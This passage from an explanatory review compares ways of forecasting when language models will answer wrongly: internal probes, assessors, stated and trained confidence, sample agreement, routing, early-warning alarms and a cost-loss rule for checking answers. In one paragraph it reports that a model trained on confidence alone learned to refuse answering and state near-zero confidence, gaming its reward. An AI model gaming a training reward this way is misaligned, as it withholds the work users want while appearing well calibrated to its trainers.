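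Builders usually try many layers and token positions, choose the best using one set of held-out questions, and test the resulting probe on another. A probe with thousands of weights can easily memorise a few hundred questions, so builders penalise large weights or compress the activations first. The *Geometry* study compresses them to 16 numbers.

A probe is in effect an assessor whose features come from inside the subject model. It does not need a generated answer, but it does need access to the model's weights, because the activations exist only while the model is running. OpenAI could probe ChatGPT, but the voter cannot, because she receives only text. A successful probe proves only that the information is present. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* notes that whether the model uses it is a separate question.

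### Mathematics and coding

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained probes for several open models, including versions of Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They compared each probe with two simple assessors, one using weighted counts of the question's words and the other using only the question's length. The table shows the AUROC for forecasting whether a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B would be correct.

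| Test | Linear probe | Word counts | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The wording of a competition problem is already quite predictive of whether the model will fail, probably because MATH covers many topics and levels of difficulty. The probe has a much larger advantage on the school problems, which resemble each other more.

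On coding problems, word counts came closer to the probe. In predicting whether at least one of five attempts by a small Qwen coding model would work, word counts had an AUROC of 0.86 and the probe had 0.91. For the first attempt alone, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe and 0.657 for prompt length.

### When the model reasons for longer

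GPT-OSS-20B can reason with low, medium or high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues used a linear probe to predict whether the model's majority answer among five samples would be correct. The probe's average AUROC over three mathematics tests fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the high-effort AUROC to 0.76. The researchers take this as a sign that the activations still contained the information, but in a form that a linear probe could not extract.

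The results look different for each test separately. The table gives the linear probe's AUROC, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

| Test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 (86.6%) | 0.842 (91.4%) | 0.855 (92.0%) |
| GSM8K | 0.767 (90.0%) | 0.660 (93.3%) | 0.680 (94.4%) |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 (40.0%) | 0.600 (83.3%) | 0.375 (93.3%) |
| AMC (not in the average) | 0.793 (60.3%) | 0.735 (77.8%) | 0.691 (83.7%) |

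The probe did not get worse on MATH. Much of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, a contest with only 30 problems. At high effort the model got 28 of them right, so the probe's AUROC of 0.375 depends on how it ranked the two failures. The neural network's recovery depends on the same two failures. It scored 0.858 on AIME but did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

The decline on AMC, another set of contest problems, is much better evidence, because AMC has 2,975 problems and the model still failed nearly 500 of them at high effort. Longer reasoning therefore seems to make some failures harder to forecast, but the drop from 0.78 to 0.64 is a poor measure of how much harder.

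One possible cause is that a more accurate model produces fewer failures for the probe to learn from. The AMC probe trained on 640 problems, which would have included about 250 failures at low effort and about 100 at high effort. The MATH probe trained on 6,000 problems and would still have had nearly 500 failures at high effort, which fits its steady AUROC. GSM8K fits this explanation less well, because its probe should have had about 270 failures at high effort but scored only 0.680.

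Another possibility is that the outcome is determined during the reasoning. A model that answers immediately has done much of its computation by the last prompt token, but one that reasons for thousands of tokens has done very little of it. If some of its attempts at the same problem succeed and others fail, no forecast from the question alone can predict which will fail. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, is as accurate on MATH as GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, yet its probe had an AUROC of only 0.74, a difference that a shortage of failures cannot explain.

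*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's activations can help predict whether its answer will be correct soon after it starts reasoning. The model studied passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the probe's AUROC is imprecise. A fine-tuned language model that read the same opening text could match the probe across questions. But the activations helped to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which a forecast made before the reasoning could not do.

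Grading errors, which matter most for accurate models, may contribute as well.

### What people find hard and what the model finds hard

The AMC problems have difficulty ratings based on students' results. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one probe to predict these ratings and another to predict the model's own success rate. They scored both by rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the problems in exactly the right order. The correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the success-rate correlation fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high reasoning effort.

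Part of this gap comes from noisier targets, since the researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on each problem from only five attempts. But the correlation was still only 0.64 for the Qwen models, where they used 50 attempts.

The evidence suggests that a failure probe measures more than how hard a problem would be for a person. At every level of effort, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted the model's failures better than the student ratings did. As effort increased, the correlation between the probe's forecasts and those ratings fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

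### Choosing a model for each question

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each question to one of five options: two 7-billion-parameter models, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three levels of effort. Each option had its own probe, and the router picked the one with the highest value of:

predicted probability of success − λ × cost

The cost is on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the user cares about it. Each model's value is its forecast minus λ times its cost. Suppose a cheap model has a forecast of 0.7 and a cost of 0, and an expensive one has a forecast of 0.9 and a cost of 1. With λ at 0.1, their values are 0.7 and 0.8, so the question goes to the expensive model. With λ at 0.4, the values are 0.7 and 0.5, so it goes to the cheap one.

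| Method on MATH | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Random choice | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Probes, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probes, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect knowledge of which models succeed | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The probes matched the accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. Most of that saving doesn't require a probe, though, because using medium effort for every question costs slightly less than the router and loses only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. The result with λ at 0 may be more impressive, because the router was more accurate than any single option and still cost a third less than high effort. The researchers tried many values of λ on the test problems, but a real user would have to choose one in advance.

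The router didn't help on GSM8K because one of the cheapest models was already as accurate as any other. The last row of the table shows how much a better forecast would help on MATH.

### Activations at the start of the answer

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, took activations from the first token of the answer instead of the end of the prompt. They trained random forests on these activations from six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using trivia questions and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The classifiers predicted whether an answer was correct with about 75% accuracy.

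Gemma 2 9B answered 73.5% of the trivia test questions correctly, so a forecaster that always predicts success would be 73.5% accurate. The classifier was 78.5% accurate, only five percentage points better, and its AUROC was only 0.616. Across all the models, the AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.77 on trivia and from 0.58 to 0.74 on MMLU.

A more elaborate method converts the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities, then measures how uncertain those probabilities are and how highly they rank the token the model wrote. It did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on trivia and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. On both tests, the inner layers predicted correctness better than the final layer alone, so a model's output probabilities seem to omit some of the information in its activations.

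Liu and colleagues also asked each model for its confidence, both before and after it answered. On MMLU, the activations predicted better than stated confidence for all six models, which fits the idea of a "readout failure". On trivia, they predicted better for only four. Llama 3 8B's stated confidence after answering had an AUROC of 0.783, well above the 0.647 from its activations.

### Damaged questions

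Real prompts often contain typing errors or badly scanned text. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged questions by deleting words, replacing them, scrambling their letters or inserting irrelevant sentences. They trained probes to predict whether each of five models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, would still answer correctly. The probes used only first-layer activations at the last prompt token.

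The average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.80, depending on the model. When Garg and Beck flagged the riskiest 10% of inputs, they caught 16.4% to 33.4% of the failures, while random flagging would catch 10%. Between 57.6% and 76.6% of the flagged inputs failed. The share caught looks low partly because failures were common. If 40% of inputs fail, even a perfect forecaster that flags 10% of inputs would catch only a quarter of the failures.

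A more serious concern is that these results combine lightly and heavily damaged inputs, so a probe could forecast failure well just by measuring the damage. Other probes in the study could tell damaged inputs from clean ones almost perfectly after a single layer. Later layers added little to the failure forecast, which also suggests that the probe depends more on how damaged the text is than on how the model processes it. Such a probe would still be useful for deciding when to ask a user for a cleaner copy, but a program that counts misspelled words might do part of that job.

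### Detecting a failure and warning of it

A probe can also run on every token while the model writes. Its alarm might come before anything has gone wrong, or only after the failure is obvious. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows that AUROC can miss this difference completely.

They studied a failure with a clear starting point, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its length limit. Three open models wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked its marks on the test responses. The evaluation method, called PREWARN, has three steps:

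1. Set the alarm threshold on one set of responses so that no more than a chosen share of the healthy ones, such as 5%, trigger it.
2. Run the probe with that threshold on new responses.
3. Compare the position of the first alarm in each failed response with the start of the loop.

A rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches the 4,096-token limit shows why the third step matters. Every looping response reaches the limit and healthy responses almost never do, so the rule has an AUROC of about 0.999. But its typical alarm comes about 3,000 tokens or more after the loop began, and it never gives advance warning.

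| Subject model | Probe's AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Same, for random alarms | Typical first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The three probes have nearly the same AUROC, but only the first two usually raise an alarm in time. For Apertus alone, 27 ways of training a probe all gave an AUROC above 0.997, but the share of loops with an early alarm ranged from under 50% to 72%.

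The differences could in principle be far larger, because AUROC here depends only on the highest score a probe gives anywhere in a response. De Negri and colleagues kept that score but rearranged or removed the others, and the share of early alarms ranged from about 1% to 96% with no change in AUROC. Nobody could use these artificial monitors, but they prove that AUROC places almost no limit on when an alarm comes.

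Some of the real warnings may partly reflect response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe can do better by detecting that a response is already long. The warnings also depend on the kind of prompt. For Llama, the share of early alarms fell to 20% on prompts from sources absent from training.

De Negri and colleagues cite a hospital example of the same problem. A well-known model for predicting sepsis had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 on those it made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before doctors had begun to respond, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

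### Robots

For a voter using a chatbot, an alarm that comes after the chatbot has finished writing works just as well as an earlier one, as long as she sees it before she acts. A robot acts as it goes, so an alarm has to come before it drops a glass to be of any use.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), by Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, describes a probe for models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The probe is a small neural network that follows the model's activations from step to step. They labelled the moment of failure in each recorded attempt and trained the probe only on the steps before it. They argue that later steps teach a probe what a failed attempt looks like, which doesn't help it predict one.

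The probe's score was the share of failures it caught by the time they happened, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20% at best. In simulated tasks that needed a skill absent from training, the probe scored 39%, compared with 30% for the strongest earlier probe. It scored 68% on new attempts at familiar tasks. With a real robot on unfamiliar tasks, it scored 26%, compared with 25% for the earlier probe.

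An operator also needs to know how often an alarm is genuine. Suppose 20% of attempts fail, and a probe catches 60% of the failures in time but also interrupts 10% of the successful attempts. Then 100 attempts would produce 12 timely alarms and 8 false ones, so 60% of these alarms would be genuine. Podolinsky and colleagues choose a threshold that should keep both error rates within limits set by the operator. If no threshold can do so, their method returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated trials, depending on the limits.

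The probe adds 0.12 milliseconds to each 400-millisecond step, which leaves time to stop the robot before its next movement. In one demonstration, a simulated robot was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drying rack. The alarm paused it, a correction moved the arm towards the right compartment, and the robot finished the task. The researchers present this as an illustration and did not measure how often such corrections succeed.

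## The methods compared on the same questions

A method's published AUROC depends partly on the test used. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports the AUROC of semantic entropy on several benchmarks for one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. It was 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.54 on another, where nearly all the model's answers were wrong. The AUROC of agreement between an agent's runs also varied, from 0.93 on household tasks to 0.67 on shopping.

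Forecasts can also be better when they are made after the system has answered. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama 3 70B would answer MMLU questions correctly. Qwen's AUROC was 0.753 when it saw only the question and 0.875 when it also saw Llama's answer. Vote share, which needs finished answers, therefore has an advantage over an assessor that never sees one.

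Comparisons between methods are safer when researchers ran them on the same questions. Ding tested three signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Vote share had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence did better than vote share when he accepted answers from the most confident downwards, with an average error rate of 0.30 compared with 0.44. With so few questions, chance could explain all these differences.

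Larger comparisons give clearer results. An outsider usually predicts a model's failures about as well as the model itself does. Assessors and probes work well on the subject they were trained on but lose most of their advantage on other subjects.

### Does a model know more about its failures than an outsider?

The voter cannot read ChatGPT's activations, so if the useful information exists only inside the model, she depends on its developer for a good forecast. Otherwise, an outside organisation with good records could make the forecast for her.

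Xiao and colleagues trained both Qwen and Llama to predict both models' results on MMLU. The table gives the AUROC.

| Predictor | Qwen's results, question only | Llama's results, question only | Qwen's results, with answer | Llama's results, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models' failures, especially when it could read the answers. This suggests that the models don't have much private knowledge of their weaknesses. If they did, each should be the best predictor of itself. Qwen also gets more MMLU questions right (83.5%, against 78.3% for Llama), so it is probably better at noticing a wrong answer.

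Llama could still have some private knowledge that its lower ability hides. One way to look for it is to subtract Qwen's lead in predicting Llama from its lead in predicting Qwen. For forecasts from the question alone, the difference is 0.031 − 0.006 = 0.025, and for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the two models it is 0.018. These differences could be small self-advantages or chance, and both are negative when the predictors see the answers.

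Training might also have obscured some self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues had five smaller models judge each other's answers without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models, but it was worse at judging its own answers than any other model's.

A predictor trained on many models' results did better than self-prediction. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is right. They call the result a generalized correctness model. Its AUROC on Llama 3 70B's answers was 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). It also matched a predictor trained on Qwen3-32B's own results at predicting that model's correctness, although Qwen3-32B was not among the eight.

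Most of what the generalized model learned seems to apply to any subject model. In a version that was given only the question and the chosen option, removing the subject model's name lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847.

### Asking 20 models what they can do

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. They then chose a typical model for each benchmark (two for general knowledge) and compared several ways of predicting that model's success. The model's own judgement is the share of 20 samples in which it answered yes. The pooled judgement is the average of one yes-or-no answer from every model. The classifier uses simple features of the text, such as its length and how often words like "maybe" and "wait" appear. The table gives the AUROC.

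| Subject and model | Own judgement | Pooled judgement | Classifier, question and reasoning about confidence | Classifier, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 | 0.662 |
| Competition mathematics, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 | 0.634 |
| Academic subjects, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 | 0.635 |
| Scientific coding, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.543 |
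| Olympiad mathematics, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 | 0.564 |
| General knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 | 0.536 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 | 0.502 |

The pooled judgement beat the model's own in every row but one, where they were nearly equal. This is good evidence that the models' judgements contain shared information about which questions are hard for language models in general. However, pooling requires querying every model.

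The classifier beat the model's own judgement on law, competition mathematics and academic subjects. It reads the model's reasoning about its confidence, so it is not fully external, although Moran and Whiting call it that. Its success suggests that the reasoning contains information that the final yes or no omits. The version that sees only the question is closer to an external predictor. It clearly beat the model's judgement on law, about tied with it on two benchmarks and did worse on the rest.

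Moran and Whiting also compared the models in pairs, to test whether the model with more confidence that it could answer a question did better on it. The rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in success was only 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad problems, and it vanished among models of similar accuracy.

The apparent exception was competition mathematics, at 0.072, where the effect came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. When asked whether they could solve a problem, reasoning models often started solving it. That can still produce a useful forecast, but it takes much of the computation that a real attempt would.

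These results are based on models' answers about themselves. In the pairwise test, each model gave a single yes or no with no randomness, so its answer could not convey finer information about its chances of success. Its activations could still contain that information.

### Evidence from activations

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for private information in the activations of four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained one probe on a model's own activations and others on different models' activations for the same questions. All the probes predicted whether the first model would answer correctly.

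On the full tests, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage. But in the main comparison of three models, two models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe that detects when one model will fail therefore also predicts most of the other's failures, and this overlap could hide any private information.

Ashuach and colleagues then kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In all but one case, the model's own activations now predicted better on factual questions, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. The advantage reached 0.081 at the best layer. It was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, which is consistent with it coming from the model retrieving a fact. On mathematics questions, there was no consistent advantage at any depth.

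This design can detect private information but is a poor measure of how useful that information is. The two models have opposite results on every remaining question, so any information in the other model's activations about that model's own success lowers the score of forecasts made from them. The forecasts were also weak. For Gemma 2 9B on trivia, which had the largest average advantage, the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 from its own activations and 0.50 from another model's.

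A successful probe may not need access to the activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small Qwen model whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe still separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.964.

However, the gap between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" alone had an AUROC of 0.887. The model always favoured "yes", but less strongly for invalid conclusions. Requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as a yes raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.989, only slightly higher than the 0.980 from the output probabilities.

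When the models wrote their own conclusions, the text often predicted failure better than the activations did. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. Ghosh and colleagues found something similar for probes that predicted disagreement among sampled answers to factual questions. At the first layer where these probes became informative, word counts from the question predicted disagreement at least as well in 9 of 11 combinations of model and test.

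So activations probably contain some private information about factual recall, which depends on what a particular model learned. But this information seems too limited to give the model's developer a large advantage over an outsider with good records.

### Forecasts on unfamiliar subjects

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained several forecasters on mathematics and tested them on mathematics, coding and factual questions. All of them make the forecast before the answer. The assessor is a small language model that reads the question, and the probe is a small neural network that reads the subject model's activations. Li and colleagues' own method trains the subject model to state its confidence and then answer. They reward the two parts separately:

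reward for confidence = −(stated confidence − success rate in a group of attempts)²

reward for the answer = 1 if right, 0 if wrong

Each reward affects only its own part of the text, which closes the loophole in training on the Brier score alone. When Li and colleagues trained a model for accuracy first and then for confidence alone, it learned to refuse to answer and state almost zero confidence.

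The table gives the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with the ECE in brackets.

| Forecast | Mathematics | Coding | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no special training | 0.61 (0.52) | 0.57 (0.22) | 0.63 (0.58) |
| Assessor | 0.83 (0.24) | 0.55 (0.29) | 0.61 (0.26) |
| Probe | 0.84 (0.12) | 0.62 (0.71) | 0.64 (0.21) |
| Trained confidence | 0.71 (0.10) | 0.72 (0.16) | 0.69 (0.26) |

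The assessor and the probe did best on mathematics, but on the other subjects they ranked answers little better than untrained stated confidence did. Trained stated confidence was about as good on new subjects as on mathematics.

The probe's forecasts on coding were also far too low. The model solved 77% of the coding problems, but the probe gave most of them a very small chance of success.

The large gap between the probe and trained confidence in mathematics is unreliable because half of each average comes from two contests with only 30 problems each. Without those contests, the probe averages 0.79 and trained confidence averages 0.75. For the 3-billion-parameter model, trained confidence is slightly ahead.

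The results on new subjects are more consistent. Li and colleagues repeated the test with two smaller Qwen models, with Llama 3 8B, and with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on coding instead of mathematics. Across the five settings, the AUROC on subjects absent from training was 0.67 to 0.76 for trained confidence, 0.55 to 0.66 for the assessor, and 0.51 to 0.66 for the probe.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the methods require different training of the subject model. The version that stated its confidence was slightly less accurate than the version used with the assessor and probe (48% against 50% in mathematics, for example), so the methods were not predicting exactly the same failures.

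Li and colleagues also compared their method with two that require the model to answer first. One used vote share, and the other used a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward to state its confidence after answering.

| Forecast | Mathematics | Coding | Factual questions | Tokens before the forecast, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 9,549 |
| Trained confidence, after the answer | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 840 |
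| Trained confidence, before the answer | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 10 |

Waiting for the model's answer before forecasting helped in mathematics but not in coding. Waiting takes 840 tokens and forecasting early takes 10, but the difference is smaller in practice because the 840 include an answer that the user probably wanted anyway. The early forecast saves computation only if the user sometimes decides not to run the model.

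A predictor that reads the answer may transfer better. Xiao and colleagues took a generalized correctness model trained on MMLU and tested it on trivia questions. Its AUROC of 0.896 matched that of a predictor trained on trivia, but its ECE was higher, at 0.105 compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data reduced the ECE to 0.031. However, MMLU and trivia both test a lot of factual knowledge, so moving between them is a smaller change than moving from mathematics to coding.

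How much worse predictions get on a new topic also depends on the features used. The assessor based on demand ratings still had an AUROC of 0.75 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.84 on familiar ones. Changes in how the subject model works also matter. Linear probes did worse on some mathematics tests when the model reasoned for longer.

### Self-report, token probability and agreement

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared three training-free signals for forecasting the probability that a model's mark was right. Seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters marked 22,755 student responses in chemistry, general science and electronics, deciding whether each met a requirement. The AUROC figures in the table are averages over the three sets of responses.

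| Signal | ECE, all models | AUROC, smaller models | AUROC, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated from 1 to 10 | 0.166 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.229 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the "yes" or "no" token | 0.235 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend stated confidence because it had the best calibration and takes only one run. But none of the signals was good at finding wrong marks. On the general science responses, the larger models were right 78.3% of the time. Always forecasting 0.783 would give a Brier score of about 0.170, so Forecaster A would have done better than stated confidence, which scored 0.183.

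Agreement did poorly because all five samples gave the same mark in 89.5% of cases. The samples had few ways to differ because each mark was a yes-or-no decision.

On factual and mathematical questions, agreement can be much more useful. Ghosh and colleagues compared methods on 842 questions, and agreement gave better forecasts than stated confidence. A probe, with a Brier score of 0.152, did better than stated confidence but worse than agreement. It might have done better if they had trained it to predict correctness instead of disagreement.

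Stated confidence also depended on how Ghosh and colleagues asked for it. They had the models give a number, give a phrase, and choose between answering and passing, and the correlations between the three were only −0.07 to 0.25. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence.

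In other comparisons, token probability or sampling also detected errors better than stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on difficult factual questions and found an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.62 for calibrated token probability. On open-ended questions about images, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence was close to guessing and that methods that compare the meanings of several samples worked best.

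It makes sense to combine signals, since no single one is best everywhere. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 methods that use only a model's text, on four models and four sets of questions. No method was consistently best, but those that combined several signals did well under most conditions. In Ding's small GPQA test, averaging the rankings from his three signals gave the lowest ECE, 0.13, though again the difference could be due to chance.

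Combining signals is likely to help most when they fail on different questions. For example, agreement among a model's own samples often fails on different questions than disagreement with other models does.

### The methods side by side

The next table gives typical results from every kind of evidence. The weather correlations and the AUROCs are on different scales, since a useless predictor has a correlation of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5. There is no fixed conversion between them, so a correlation of 0.6 is not necessarily worse than an AUROC of 0.7. The AUROCs also come from different tests, so they indicate what to expect from each method but can't be used to rank the methods. The costs exclude training and collecting graded answers.

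| Method | What it needs | When it is available | Cost per forecast | Typical discrimination | Effect of unfamiliar conditions | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | Several weather forecasts for the same time | Before the weather occurs | One model run per member | Correlation with error of 0.3 to 0.7 | Varies by region and lead time | Faults that all members share |
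| Assessor | Graded past answers | Before the model runs | Very low, or one pass through a language model | AUROC of 0.84 on familiar mixed benchmarks, often below 0.7 within one | Falls to between 0.55 and 0.75 | Difficulty that its features miss |
| Correctness model that reads the answer | Graded answers from one or more models | After the answer | One pass through a language model | AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 | Ranking held on one new test, but calibration got worse | Errors that the reading model cannot recognise |
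| Agreement among samples | Repeated runs | After several answers | Usually 5 to 10 runs | AUROC of 0.65 to 0.88 on short factual questions, 0.55 to 0.57 in grading | No training to go out of date, but varies by task | Errors that every sample repeats |
| Disagreement with other models | Access to other models | After the answer | At least one pass through another model | Better on average than disagreement among a model's own samples | Depends on which models it compares | Errors that the models share |
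| Stated confidence, no special training | One extra question | Before or after the answer | A few tokens | AUROC usually 0.5 to 0.65, sometimes near 0.8 | Varies by task and wording | Confidently stated errors |
| Trained confidence | Access to train the model, and questions with known answers | Before or after the answer | About 10 tokens | AUROC of 0.6 to 0.88 | Ranking mostly holds, but calibration gets worse | If stated early, differences between attempts |
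| Token probability | Access to token probabilities | After the answer | Almost none | AUROC of 0.55 to 0.7 in recent tests | Varies by task and needs recalibration | Wrong answers with high probability |
| Probe | Model weights and graded answers | Once the model has read the question | Almost none | AUROC of 0.65 to 0.85 in mathematics | Falls to between 0.5 and 0.66 on new subjects | If read early, failures that begin during the reasoning |

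## Deciding when to rely on, check or reroute an answer

A failure forecast is useful only if it changes what someone does with an answer. That depends on the forecast's AUROC, the resources a check takes, and the harm an unnoticed error would do. When checking takes few enough resources relative to that harm, or the reverse, a simple rule can save a lot even with a mediocre forecast. Leaving the decision to people has worked less well, because they often trust wrong answers even when they can see a confidence score.

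### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a standard rule for acting on an uncertain forecast. Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* describes a user who loses an amount L in bad weather unless she pays C for protection beforehand. She does best over time by paying whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L.

For an AI answer, C is the cost of checking it and L is the cost of relying on it when it is wrong. If the failure probability is p, relying on the answer costs p × L on average. Checking costs C every time, assuming that a check always finds and repairs an error. So the user should check when:

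p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

Suppose the voter needs two minutes to look up the deadline on her county's website, and would give up ten hours to avoid missing the election. C/L is then 2 ÷ 600, or about 0.3%. Hardly any forecast would be reliable enough to show that the risk is that low, so she should check the date regardless.

### What a forecast is worth

A forecast can help more when the time a check takes is closer to the time lost to an unnoticed error. Suppose a help desk uses an AI system to answer 1,000 queries, and 50 of the answers are wrong. A check takes 2 minutes and an unnoticed error wastes 60, so C/L is 3.3%. A well-calibrated forecast puts 600 queries at 1% risk and 400 at 11%, with an AUROC of about 0.75. Only the 400 are worth checking, because their risk is above 3.3%.

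| Policy | Minutes spent on checks | Minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Check everything | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Check the 400 riskier answers | 800 | 360 | 1,160 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Without a forecast, the help desk can only treat every answer alike, and its best fixed policy is to check everything. Richardson measures a forecast's value by how far it moves the user from that baseline towards perfect foresight:

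value = (cost of best fixed policy − cost with forecast) ÷ (cost of best fixed policy − cost with perfect foresight)

Here the value is (2,000 − 1,160) ÷ (2,000 − 100) = 0.44, so the forecast captures 44% of the possible saving.

The same forecast can be worth more to one user than to another. According to an ECMWF newsletter article, the value for a given event and forecast system depends only on C/L. The next table keeps the two-minute check and changes the loss from an error.

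| Cost of an unnoticed error | C/L | Best use of the forecast | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13.3% | Check nothing | 0 |
| 25 minutes | 8.0% | Check the riskier 400 | 0.26 |
| 40 minutes | 5.0% | Check the riskier 400 | 0.51 |
| 60 minutes | 3.3% | Check the riskier 400 | 0.44 |
| 120 minutes | 1.7% | Check the riskier 400 | 0.25 |
| 300 minutes | 0.7% | Check everything | 0 |

In the first and last rows, both risk levels fall on the same side of C/L, so the user treats every answer alike, as she would have without a forecast. The forecast therefore has no value to her. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* likewise found that some users could not benefit from a single weather forecast, even after forecasters converted it into probabilities.

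The value is highest when C/L equals the overall failure rate, because checking everything and checking nothing are then equally good. At that point, the value is the share of failures flagged minus the share of right answers flagged, which here is 0.88 − 0.37 = 0.51.

A general score can hide a large benefit to particular users. Richardson explains that the proportional improvement in the Brier score equals the average value over users whose C/L is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The help desk's forecast improves the Brier score by only 5%, because it is useless to anyone with a C/L above 11%, but it saves this help desk 840 minutes.

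The rule also depends on calibration. Suppose the forecast sorted the queries the same way but gave the two groups risks of 0.2% and 2.2%. Its AUROC would still be 0.75, but both risks would be below C/L, so the help desk would check nothing and lose 3,000 minutes. That is worse than ignoring the forecast and checking everything. As with Forecaster C, the help desk could use a record of past results to correct the risk estimates.

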